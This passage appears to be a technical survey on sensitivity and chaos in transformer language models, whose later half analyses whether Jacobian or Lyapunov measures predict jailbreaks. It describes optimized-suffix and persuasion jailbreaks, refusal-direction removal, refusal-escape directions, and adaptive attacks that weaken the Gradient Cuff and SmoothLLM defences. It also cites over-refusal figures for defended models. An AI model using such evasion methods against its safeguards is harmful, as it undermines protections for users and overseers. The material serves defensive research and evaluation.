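The smallest possible edit to a text replaces, adds or removes one token, and a replacement token's embedding may be far from the original's. Because text cannot change by infinitesimal amounts, a Jacobian with respect to the text itself does not exist.

Researchers perturb the embeddings instead of the tokens. Embeddings are ordinary vectors, so the perturbation can be as small as numerical precision allows, and power iteration works as it does for images. But the perturbed vector usually matches no token, so nobody could produce it by typing. The most sensitive direction in embedding space may also point away from every real token.

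One can use the gradient to estimate the effect of a real edit. Replacing a token with embedding $e_a$ by one with embedding $e_b$ changes a score $f$ by approximately $\nabla f\cdot(e_b-e_a)$. This is the same linear estimate used for classifiers, but here the two embeddings fix the distance, so the estimate should be checked against the change in $f$ from the actual replacement.

Perturbing the residual stream in the middle of the network shows which later layers amplify a change. But a perturbation at layer 20, for example, may be one that no input could cause.

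Researchers can also measure how one token affects another. In *Neural ODE Transformers*, Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) used a Lyapunov exponent to show which earlier words most affect the prediction of the next one. In a sentence about the band BIGBANG, the method highlighted the band's name when the next word was "its". Their equation includes only the direct influence of one token on another, not influence that passes through a third, so it does not give the full derivative. They use the method to interpret predictions and leave adversarial robustness to future work.

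### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each token computes a score for every token it can attend to, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the tokens' vectors, multiplied by weight matrices. In standard *dot-product attention*, the score is a product of the two tokens' vectors.

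Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. A small example shows why. Take three tokens with one feature each, $-s$, 0 and $s$, and set all the weight matrices to 1. The middle token gives every token a score of 0, so each gets a weight of one third and the output is 0. If the middle token moves to a small value $\delta$, the scores of the outer tokens become $-s\delta$ and $s\delta$. The weights shift towards $s$, and the output becomes approximately

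$$\frac{2s^2+1}{3}\,\delta .$$

The amplification is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$. It grows roughly as $s^2$ because the scores and the tokens being averaged each contribute a factor of $s$, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs.

Luo and colleagues prove that the softmax has an exact Lipschitz constant of 1/2, correcting an earlier published value of 1, so the softmax itself does not amplify changes to its input. Most transformers also normalize the token vectors before attention, which limits their length and keeps the attention step's amplification finite. This worst-case bound can still be far larger than the amplification on real text.

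*Chaos in reason* separates the effect of a perturbation on attention into two parts. One changes the attention weights, and the other passes through the weighted average with those weights held fixed. The paper argues that the second part cannot amplify a perturbation by more than the norm of the model's weight matrices, because the attention weights are positive and sum to 1. This bound holds for the largest change in any single token, but not for the Euclidean length of the change over the whole sequence. If all $N$ tokens attend only to the first one, a perturbation of that token appears $N$ times in the output, and its Euclidean length grows by a factor of $\sqrt N$.

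The paper's measurements fit this. Power iteration on the attention Jacobian gave a largest singular value above 1 at every layer, and this value grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt N$. Attention Jacobian norms are therefore comparable only between texts of equal length, unless one measures the change in the worst-affected token, as Emadi does.

### Local bounds and JaSMin

For one particular text, the attention weights are known, and they limit how strongly the softmax can respond. If the weights are $p_1,\dots,p_N$, the softmax Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$. The absolute values in row $i$ add up to $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so its largest singular value is at most the largest of these sums. For two tokens this is exact:

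| Attention weights | Largest singular value of the softmax Jacobian |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 on each of 100 tokens | 0.01 |

The softmax is most sensitive when two tokens share all the attention weight equally. It is much less sensitive when one token gets nearly all the weight or many tokens each get a little.

In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) use sharper bounds of this kind to derive a local Lipschitz bound for a whole attention block. Their training method, JaSMin (Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization), adds a penalty that reduces the softmax term in each block to try to control the local Lipschitz constant of the complete model. They also connect the distribution of attention to gradient size and training stability.

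A smaller softmax term does not by itself make a model more robust. The value matrix, which transforms the tokens before averaging, could double in size while the softmax term halves, cancelling the reduction. Training could also reduce the term by sharpening attention. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and training multiplies all the scores by 10. The weights become 0.98 and 0.02, and the softmax term falls from 0.48 to 0.03. But the scores are now ten times as sensitive to the input, so the combined sensitivity falls only from 0.48 to 0.34. At a nearby input where the two tokens are tied, the combined sensitivity rises from 0.5 to 5.

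JaSMin therefore needs the same kind of paired test that a penalty on the exponent needs. Attention in trained models is also often somewhere between fully concentrated and fully spread out. In the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model studied in *Chaos in reason*, the entropy of the attention weights was between 40% and 80% of its maximum, so the softmax can still respond to perturbations.

### Exponents during training

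In November 2026, Farid published measurements of the depth exponent in Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers) at successive stages of training. Each measurement is an average over eight 16-token prompts, with the entire residual stream of all 16 tokens as the state.

The stream vector gets longer from layer to layer, so Farid subtracts the logarithm of this growth from each layer's exponent, which gives the logarithm of the relative growth defined earlier. Each layer's Jacobian includes normalization. For the full stack, Farid reports the exponent without subtracting stream growth. The alignment ratio is this exponent divided by the average of the uncorrected layer exponents. It would be 1 if each layer's most stretched output direction lined up with the next layer's most sensitive input direction.

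| | 70M, start | 70M, end | 160M, start | 160M, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average layer exponent, minus stream growth | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment ratio | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Whole-stack exponent, minus stream growth | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |

The last row is calculated from the other three. For Pythia-70M at the start, the average uncorrected layer exponent is 0.87/0.67, or 1.30. Subtracting 0.75 leaves 0.55 for the growth of the stream, and subtracting this 0.55 from 0.87 gives 0.32.

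Without this correction, the whole-stack exponent of Pythia-70M at the end of training corresponds to a perturbation growing about 700-fold over six layers. Relative to the stream, the perturbation grows only about sixfold, about as much as before training. The falling alignment between layers offsets the growing sensitivity of each layer.

The whole-stack exponent also settles early. In Pythia-70M, it stays between 1.11 and 1.18 from step 4,000 of 143,000 onward, while the layer exponents are still rising at the last checkpoint. Because the whole-stack exponent changes so little, it cannot predict differences in robustness between later checkpoints of the same model. The layer exponents or the alignment ratio might predict them, but Farid leaves open whether the ratio predicts robustness.

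The sample is small, and using the length of the whole stream could be a problem in larger models. In trained transformers, a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If they belong to one token, that token can dominate the length, and the subtraction then gives little information about the other 15 tokens.

*Chaos in reason* followed a small finite perturbation through a model of 28 layers. The perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to its starting size, with a fitted exponent of $0.993\pm0.007$. The Jacobian therefore describes the effect of perturbations of this size well, though not necessarily the effect of replacing a token.

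### When two generated texts diverge

The same paper, published in July 2026, also studied text generation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer. The researchers perturbed the embeddings of a prompt by a total length of about 0.0004, let the model continue with greedy decoding, and compared the hidden states of the perturbed and unperturbed runs token by token.

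In about 90% of pairs, both runs wrote the same tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance rose sharply before levelling off. Without steady exponential growth, the exponent could not be estimated reliably, so the paper proposes using the number of tokens before the first difference instead.

The number of tokens generated before two texts diverge is easy to measure, but it depends on both the perturbation's growth and the margins between token scores. Suppose a perturbation never grows, but at each step it has a 1% chance of reversing the order of the top two tokens because they are nearly tied. The texts will still diverge after about 100 tokens on average. The distance between the two runs then jumps, even without chaos, because different tokens have different embeddings. Recording the gap between the top two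 scores at every step would help separate near ties from real growth.

In another experiment, the researchers limited how many tokens back the model could attend. With a window of one token, the perturbation could not reach later tokens, so the texts never diverged. With very small windows, the texts diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they never diverged, because identical new tokens filled the window and pushed out the perturbed prompt. With large windows, they diverged, but later than with very small ones. These results confirm that attention carries the perturbation forward, as it must, since no other operation in a transformer moves information between tokens, but they do not show that the perturbation grows exponentially.

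### Continuous feedback loops

A true exponent needs a state that can change by any amount. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, obtains one by not choosing a token at all. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector $x$ and computes a probability for every possible next token. The average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, then replaces $x$:

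$$F(x)=\sum_t p_t(x)\,e_t .$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. Repeating this step gives a dynamical system with a fixed rule. Some recent inference methods, such as Soft Thinking, similarly feed averaged embeddings back into the model, but their context grows with each step.

Jones discards the first 300 steps and estimates the largest Lyapunov exponent over the next 300 with the Benettin procedure. A loop counts as chaotic if this exponent is above 0.001 and the loop does not repeat with any period up to 32. The states are averages of token embeddings, so they stay within a bounded region, as the definition of chaos given earlier requires.

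The "chaotic" label depends on a limited observation time. Of 192 loops sampled from those labelled chaotic in one map of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 143 were still not periodic after 100,000 steps, and the other 49 had settled into a repeating cycle.

Eleven of fourteen dense models were chaotic at certain temperatures without any intervention. The temperature $T$ divides the scores before the softmax, so a higher value spreads the probability over more tokens. Jones also added a fixed vector, called a *steering vector*, to the residual stream at varying strengths. In one map of Llama-3.3-70B, 20.8% of the combinations of temperature and steering strength were chaotic. The search was exploratory, and Jones chose the regions after inspecting earlier scans, so such percentages do not describe how often chaos would occur in general.

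The effect of temperature follows from the derivative. If the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, then

$$DF=\frac1T\,\Sigma_p\,J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the network up to its last hidden state and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the current probabilities. For two tokens whose embeddings are a distance of 1 apart, the factor $\Sigma_p/T$ stretches perturbations by at most $p(1-p)/T$:

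| Temperature | Scores differ by 1 | Scores tied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

At high temperatures, the factor is always small. Jones proves that the loop contracts all distances, and so cannot be chaotic, above

$$T_*=\tfrac14\,D^2K,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two token embeddings and $K$ is the largest singular value of $J$ over all possible states. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, $T_*$ is at least 2,700, but the highest temperature at which an unsteered loop was chaotic was only about 1.9. The bound is correct but much too cautious to show where chaos begins.

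At low temperatures, the factor is tiny when one token has a clear lead and large when two are tied for the lead. A low enough temperature therefore rules out chaos only if the gap between the top two scores always stays above some minimum as the loop runs.

Multiplying the norms of the individual steps is again misleading. In one map, the average logarithm of these norms was 2.98 for chaotic loops and 2.57 for periodic ones, while the median exponent of the chaotic loops was only 0.30. Bounds from single steps correctly predicted the sign of the exponent for 13 of 24 sampled loops. Multiplying the Jacobians over blocks of 16 steps before taking the norm raised this to 22.

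Jones also tested whether chaos in the loop predicts errors in ordinary sampled answers. On 4,000 prompts asking for the product of two two-digit numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 7.1 percentage points less accurate when the loop was chaotic. After controlling for the difficulty of each problem, it was 0.15 points more accurate on the chaotic prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 1.7. The entropy of the first token's probabilities, which takes a single forward pass to compute, accounted for nearly all of the original gap.

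### Whether anyone has measured a generation exponent

Farid writes that the generation exponent has not been measured for language models, but a table in the same paper lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing *Chaos in reason* and Jones. Both statements can be true if they refer to different quantities. *Chaos in reason* measured divergence in ordinary text but found no reliable exponent. Jones measured exponents, but in a loop where the prompt is fixed and no tokens are chosen. There is still no reliable exponent for ordinary generation, where the model chooses discrete tokens and the text grows.

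The Lyapunov exponent may be the wrong quantity to measure for generated text, because it describes the limit of ever smaller perturbations. With greedy decoding, a small enough perturbation changes no token in a text of any given length, unless two tokens are exactly tied for the highest score. This is true even if the model seems chaotic under larger perturbations.

*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) defines a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for generation as the growth of the difference between two embedded texts after $m$ steps, in the limit of a vanishing initial difference. For practically every model and prompt, a small enough perturbation of the prompt changes no generated token, so that perturbation is the only difference between the texts. The exponent is then zero if the embedded text includes the prompt and minus infinity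 if it does not, so it cannot be used to compare how sensitive models are.

The definition for depth is more useful. It measures how much a particular perturbation grows between two layers, although the result depends on the perturbation's direction. A second version scales the whole state by a small percentage, but the next normalization layer removes almost all of that change.

The experiment departs from both definitions. Li and colleagues changed one number in a hidden layer and labelled each output number "convergent" if it changed by less than the hidden number had. But if a perturbation grew tenfold in total and spread evenly over the model's 5,120 features, each feature would change by only 0.14 times the original amount, and every output would be labelled convergent.

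The heat maps supporting their claim that early layers are stable and late layers are chaotic cover only one model (Qwen2-14B), one input ("Cats are animals"), and a few selected positions, which is too little evidence to establish a general pattern.

In a larger test, they set the smallest 5% of activations in every layer's output to zero. Accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. If the activations followed a Gaussian distribution, zeroing them would change the length of each layer's output by less than 1%, so the result suggests considerable sensitivity. But the intervention disturbs all 40 layers instead of only the starting state, and a drop in accuracy does not show exponential separation.

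### Rounding errors as perturbations

Even without a deliberate perturbation, two runs of the same model can produce different text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. On graphics processors, the order depends partly on the shape of the batch, so a prompt can get slightly different scores when it is batched with different prompts.

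Jones ran 384 feedback loops of Qwen2.5-0.5B twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. The two runs' most probable tokens eventually differed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones. When the matrix shapes stayed the same, the two runs were bitwise identical. In bfloat16, nearly all the loops, including the periodic ones, separated within one or two steps.

The effect on final answers is usually smaller. The next table shows how often changing the batch layout altered a model's answer, measured on 256 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Qwen2.5-7B used greedy decoding for ordinary text, and the other three models used random sampling.

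| Model | Ordinary text | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10.2% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5% | 28.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 19.9% | 19.5% |

In the three reasoning models, nearly all the changed answers came from problems on which at least one run reached its length limit. When both runs finished within the limits, changing the layout altered none of 477 answers with ordinary text and 3 of 480 with Soft Thinking. Texts with different wording can therefore reach the same answer, so the distance between two texts can greatly overstate a perturbation's effect on the answer.

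Feedback lets rounding errors build up. Jones tested this on 128 additions in bfloat16 by removing the accumulated rounding difference before every Soft Thinking step. The share of changed answers fell from 47% to 0.8% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and from 41% to zero in one with 7 billion.

Rounding also limits how small a perturbation researchers can study. In *Chaos in reason*, 16-bit rounding stopped the response of the hidden states from shrinking further once perturbations fell below a certain size. The spacing between numbers in that format is about 0.0005 for values between 0.5 and 1. The perturbations used to study generated text were about 0.0004 long, so rounding may have contributed to the divergence.

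Before measuring sensitivity, it is therefore worth running the unperturbed prompt several times with different batch layouts to see how much the scores and text vary. The perturbed and unperturbed runs should then use the same layout and the higher precision recommended earlier. If their difference is no larger than the variation between unperturbed runs, rounding alone may explain it.

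## Whether sensitivity predicts jailbreaks

No published study appears to have compared language models' Lyapunov exponents or Jacobian spectra with their jailbreak rates. The Pythia models that Farid measured have no safety training, so they have no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) theoretically links an attack's success to the product of the perturbation's size and the local sensitivity.

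The closest spectral result is about an attack that removes the direction most associated with refusing from a model's hidden states. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) relates this attack to the *stable rank* of the gradients that produce refusals, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value. If five directions carry equal strength, the stable rank is 5. Training on refusals with more varied opening words can raise the stable rank and weaken the attack. An attacker who can only type prompts cannot use this method, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary jailbreaks.

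### Optimized strings and changes of meaning

In an *optimized* jailbreak, a program searches for a string, often gibberish, that makes a harmful answer more likely when added to the prompt. Many of these programs use the model's gradients to guide the search, as attacks on image classifiers do. A *semantic* jailbreak changes what the prompt says through persuasion, role-play or reframing.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 attacks, of which eight operate only on individual tokens, 23 only on the whole prompt and three on both. The whole-prompt attacks include ciphers, translation and persuasion. All of them can replace most of the text, so the gradient at the original request may be of little use for predicting the model's response to the new one.

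Even optimized strings are not small perturbations. In the *SMOOTHLLM* experiments (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the optimized suffix. These attacks resemble image attacks in their search method, but not in the size of the change. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate safe radius for shifts in the embeddings, but states that it mainly covers swaps between similar words.

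Models can also rank differently under the two kinds of attack. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found no clear relationship between a model's size and its average jailbreak rate, although larger models were more susceptible to one sophisticated attack. Models with better general knowledge were much better at refusing direct harmful requests. A single number per model, such as an average exponent, is therefore unlikely to predict every kind of jailbreak.

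### Gradients of the refusal loss

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use a gradient to detect jailbreak prompts. If a model refuses prompt $x$ with probability $p(x)$, they define the *refusal loss* as

$$\phi(x)=1-p(x).$$

The loss is the probability that the model does not refuse, estimated by sampling ten answers and checking each for typical refusal phrases.

Backpropagation cannot pass through sampled words or a phrase check, so Gradient Cuff estimates the gradient from repeated trials. It adds the same random vector to every token's embedding, samples ten more answers and records the change in the loss. With ten random vectors $u_i$ and a step size of 0.02, the estimate is

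$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{f(e+0.02\,u_i)-f(e)}{0.02}\,u_i,$$

where $e$ stands for the prompt's embeddings and $f$ is the estimated loss. One prompt can require 110 answers.

The detector first rejects any prompt that the model refuses more than half the time. It then rejects the remaining prompts whose gradient estimate is longer than a threshold. Hu and colleagues set this threshold on harmless prompts, aiming to reject at most 5% of them. They tested the detector on six types of jailbreak, built from 100 harmful requests, and on 100 harmless prompts from real users.

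| Model | Method | Jailbreak prompts rejected | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | First step only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | First step only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Both steps | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The gradient step clearly helps, especially on Vicuna. But a large gradient estimate may mean only that the model is undecided about refusing. As with the softmax probabilities discussed earlier, the slope is close to zero for a harmless prompt the model almost never refuses and can be much larger for one it refuses a fifth of the time.

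Sampling noise has the same effect. Suppose the model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, no matter how the embeddings are perturbed. The true gradient is zero, but two sets of ten answers will differ by chance, and dividing that difference by 0.02 gives estimated slopes with a standard deviation of about 9. For a prompt that the model never refuses, every estimated slope is zero. The detector could separate these two prompts even if neither was sensitive to perturbations.

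A fairer baseline would sample all 110 answers from the unperturbed prompt and use a refusal-rate threshold much lower than one half to reject it. The one-step version in the table keeps the threshold at one half, so it does not show how much the perturbations add. The test also compares jailbreak prompts with harmless ones, whereas predicting fragility would require separating the jailbreaks that succeed from those that fail.

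### Why a fragile attack does not imply a sensitive model

SmoothLLM also perturbs prompts, but it changes characters instead of embeddings. Without a defence, optimized suffixes succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. When Robey and colleagues randomly changed 10% of a suffix's characters, the success rate fell below 1%.

That figure may be too low. The paper is inconsistent about which kinds of random change achieve that rate, and it also reports a 13.9% success rate on Vicuna for a vote over two copies with 10% of their characters replaced. An attack beats that vote only if it succeeds on both copies, so it should succeed at least as often on a single copy. Either way, the drop from 98% is large.

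The attack is fragile because the search tries a huge number of strings to find one of the rare ones that work, and most similar strings do not. A random change therefore usually restores the refusal. Similar changes do much less damage to the model's ordinary answers, which they would also ruin if the model were sensitive in general. Changing 5% of the characters was enough to halve the attack's success rate, while accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

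A suffix that kept working after random changes would be a worse sign for the model, because it would mean working suffixes fill a larger region. Measuring a model's fragility by how easily attacks on it break could therefore rank models in the wrong order.

SmoothLLM turns this weakness into a defence by altering several copies of the prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. The benefit depends on how often the model refuses a single altered copy. If the copies are independent, a vote over ten gives:

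| Chance that one altered copy fails | Chance that the vote blocks the attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

Voting makes an attack less likely to succeed if typing errors usually break it, but more likely to succeed if it usually survives them. Persuasive prompts should survive typing errors better than gibberish does. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it 29-fold on GPT-3.5.

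SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with a probabilistic assumption, which allows an altered suffix to succeed occasionally. Both guarantees apply to the attack string, so neither gives a safe distance around a harmful request.

### How the two defences fared against adaptive attacks

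Robey and colleagues could not compute gradients through SmoothLLM, so they attacked a differentiable stand-in and tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM itself. These were no stronger than ordinary suffixes. The stand-in may have been a poor match for the real defence, a problem that also arose with the classifier defences described earlier.

Hu and colleagues adapted three attacks to evade the Gradient Cuff detector. The rejection rate changed by about five percentage points or less in five of the six combinations of attack and model, but fell from 69.4% to 35.6% for PAIR on Vicuna. The adapted attacks tended to produce prompts with smaller refusal-loss gradients, so an attacker can learn to avoid the signal that the detector uses.

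SmoothLLM did worse in the same comparison. The paper gives only relative differences, which work out to a rejection rate of about 19% against adapted PAIR on Vicuna. The developers of one defence or the other ran all these tests, and a determined outsider might break the defences more often. The results already suggest that rewriting a prompt gets around both defences more effectively than optimizing a suffix.

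### Training on perturbed embeddings

Training experiments offer a way to test whether lower sensitivity causes greater resistance. *Continuous adversarial training* looks for the perturbation $\delta$ of a harmful request's embeddings that most increases the probability of a harmful answer,

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid e+\delta),$$

where the limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each token $i$. Training then makes a safe reply more likely than the harmful one at the perturbed point, while a second term preserves answers to normal requests. Embeddings are continuous, so finding $\delta^*$ takes far less computation than searching for a jailbreak in text.

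Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, explain why this training might protect against attacks made of real tokens. They study transformers without softmax that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, and an attacker who alters the last few examples. They prove an upper bound on the error under attack, and this bound falls as the training radius $\varepsilon$ grows. The bound is smallest when the singular values of the embedding matrix are neither very large nor very small.

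Because of this result, they add a penalty on the variance of those singular values. In tests on six language models and six attacks, the penalty gave a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering normal requests. This is some evidence that a spectrum can matter for jailbreaks, but the spectrum here is that of the network's first matrix, not of the full Jacobian.

Its scale can also be arbitrary. The tenfold rescaling of a pre-normalized transformer described earlier would raise the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values a hundredfold without changing the model's answers. It would also make a fixed $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller relative to the embeddings.

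Fu and Wang note that continuous adversarial training defends against rewritten prompts as well as optimized strings. Local insensitivity can't fully explain this, because a rewritten prompt is usually far outside the training radius. The training also shows the model many safe replies to harmful requests, so the model may get better at recognizing harm. Measuring the refusal gradient and the refusal margin before and after training would help separate these explanations.

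### Predicting success from hidden states

Predicting which jailbreaks will succeed doesn't require computing derivatives. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states, to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Its AUROC was 0.971–0.976, depending on the layer, which means it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure about 97% of the time.

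The same study kept the attack text fixed and varied only the harmless context around it. Both the model's resistance and the position of its hidden states along the probe's learned direction changed. A sensitivity measurement on the bare request may therefore not apply once the request is part of a longer conversation. The study does not claim that the shift in position caused the change in resistance.

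*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern for optimized suffixes. Those that pushed hidden states further from the refusal direction worked on more prompts. Shifts perpendicular to that direction also correlated with success, so a measure that tracks only the refusal direction may miss part of the effect.

Other evidence from model internals is weaker. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested 30 attacks on a Llama 2 chat model. Three static measures of the model's internal graph did not predict whether an attack succeeded, while a measure of how much the paths through the graph changed had a correlation of 0.46 with success. Only four attacks succeeded, so one or two different outcomes could change this result considerably.

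*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) shows that hidden states can be used to separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones in several models. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal training already removed, skipping the layers with the strongest signal blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Because that model lacked its refusal training, the test does not show how a model's own refusals fail.

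### Predicting jailbreak rates from other models' behaviour

The best cross-model evidence uses only the models' answers. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers. They used 79 of the models for prediction, with each model's attack success rate on a fixed set of 2,622 prompts as the target.

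Helm and colleagues sent a few of these prompts to every model and used a separate embedding model to convert the answers into vectors. Models with similar answers end up close together on an eight-dimensional map, and a new model's jailbreak rate can be predicted from its position among models with known rates. The team repeated the test 200 times, each time training on 50 models and testing on 29.

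The obvious baseline is to count how often the same few prompts succeed on the new model. Combining this count with the map reduced the average error by the following amounts:

| Prompts sent to the new model | Improvement over counting alone |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.3 |

The combination also beat the average rate of other models from the same provider once it had five prompts. The Rasch model, which allows for some prompts being harder to refuse than others, was a stronger baseline. With five prompts, its average error was 12.5 percentage points, and adding the map and the count reduced this to 10.8.

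Helm and colleagues also ranked the models to identify the most susceptible quarter. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. With 50 prompts, the map scored 0.87, and the map combined with the count scored 0.94. With that many prompts, though, counting alone did about as well, so most of the saving over a full evaluation comes from sampling fewer prompts.

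The random splits often put models from one provider in both the training and test groups. Leaving out whole providers would be a harder test. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the study does not measure how well a model resists an attacker who adapts to it.

Another of their experiments is a serious problem for any measure that depends only on a model's weights. They tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and the jailbreak rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. The weights were the same throughout, so an exponent measured without the system prompt would have predicted the same rate for all 100.

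### Directions that weaken refusal

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, come closest to a sensitivity measure designed for jailbreaks. They look for *refusal-escape directions*, small changes to the embeddings that move the model from refusing towards answering without changing its interpretation of the request as harmful. If $y$ is the hidden-state direction that leads from refusal to an answer, the refusal-escape direction is

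$$R(x)=P\,J(x)^{\top}y.$$

The product $J^{\top}y$ is the gradient of the model's tendency to answer, and $P$ removes the component that would change the perceived harmfulness. The remaining gradient is much more relevant to jailbreaks than the largest singular value of $J$, which may belong to a direction that changes the wording of an answer without affecting refusal.

Chen and colleagues studied five models and five attacks, with 100 pairs of prompts for each combination. Each pair had a harmful request the model refused and a jailbreak version it answered. They moved gradually from the refused prompt's embeddings to the jailbreak's, filling missing token positions with zeros. Many jailbreaks worked within the first 5% of the path. Refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all the local change in the model's willingness to answer.

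The second result is less informative than it sounds, because in the experiment $P$ removes only one direction, the gradient at the original request. A 20-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per token has 81,920 directions, and the experiment treats all the others as preserving the harmful meaning. Almost any change in the gradient along the path would therefore appear as a refusal-escape direction.

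The zeros cause another difficulty. These models normalize each token before attention, and the slope of that normalization is steepest at a vector of zeros, as with the earlier tokens that had almost no spread. Chen and colleagues found much larger refusal-escape directions after adding the zeros, which may partly reflect this steep slope. Normalization also enlarges very short vectors, so a token at 5% of its usual length can have much more than 5% of its usual effect, which could explain some of the early successes.

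Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no model can be completely free of refusal-escape directions and still behave as intended on harmless requests. The theorem does not rule out making those directions too weak to cause harm in practice. Every pair in the experiment is a successful jailbreak, so the data cannot show whether stronger directions predict success.

### What a relevant measure would look like

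A useful measure would apply the margin-to-gradient ratio to refusal. Let $r(x)$ be a refusal score, for example the log-odds that the model begins with a refusal rather than with an answer. It is positive when the model is more likely to refuse, so its value at a harmful request is the refusal margin. If $d$ is the change in the embeddings from that request to a reworded version, the linear estimate predicts a jailbreak when

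$$\frac{r(x)}{-\nabla r(x)\cdot d}<1,$$

provided that the denominator is positive. An invented example shows how this can disagree with an exponent:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 200 | 100 |
| Refusal margin | 4 | 12 |
| Predicted fall in refusal score | 2 | 15 |
| Margin divided by fall | 2 | 0.8 |

Model A has the larger singular value and the smaller margin, but the ratio predicts that only model B will answer the reworded request.

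Researchers should judge a jailbreak's success by the complete answer rather than its opening words, because a model can begin with a refusal and then comply, or agree and then give nothing useful. To avoid padding with zeros, they could start from a harmful request followed by harmless filler text, so that every position holds a real token before and after the change. For rewordings that alter most of the prompt, they should also check the refusal score at points between the original and the reworded prompt, since the gradient at the original may soon become inaccurate.

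The directions should come from one group of attacks, such as role-play, and the test should use other groups. The test should include attacks that failed, and every measurement should use the model's deployed system prompt. Models from one provider often share data and training methods, so they should all go in either the development set or the test set. With 24 independent providers, the correlation for an unrelated measure would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.21.

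The ratio would have to predict jailbreaks better than the refusal margin alone, a probe on the hidden states, and the success rate of ten ordinary test prompts. The comparison should also record how often each model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak. In the study by Helm and colleagues, models answered 73% of harmless requests without a defence and 41% when the prompt included an example of a refusal as a defence.

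Studies should report results for optimized strings and semantic jailbreaks separately, because a local derivative is more likely to predict the success of optimized strings, at least when the string replaces filler of the same length. If the derivative also predicted which models are vulnerable to persuasion, that would probably be because the refusal margin reflects how well a model detects harm. The margin alone should then predict this vulnerability almost as well.
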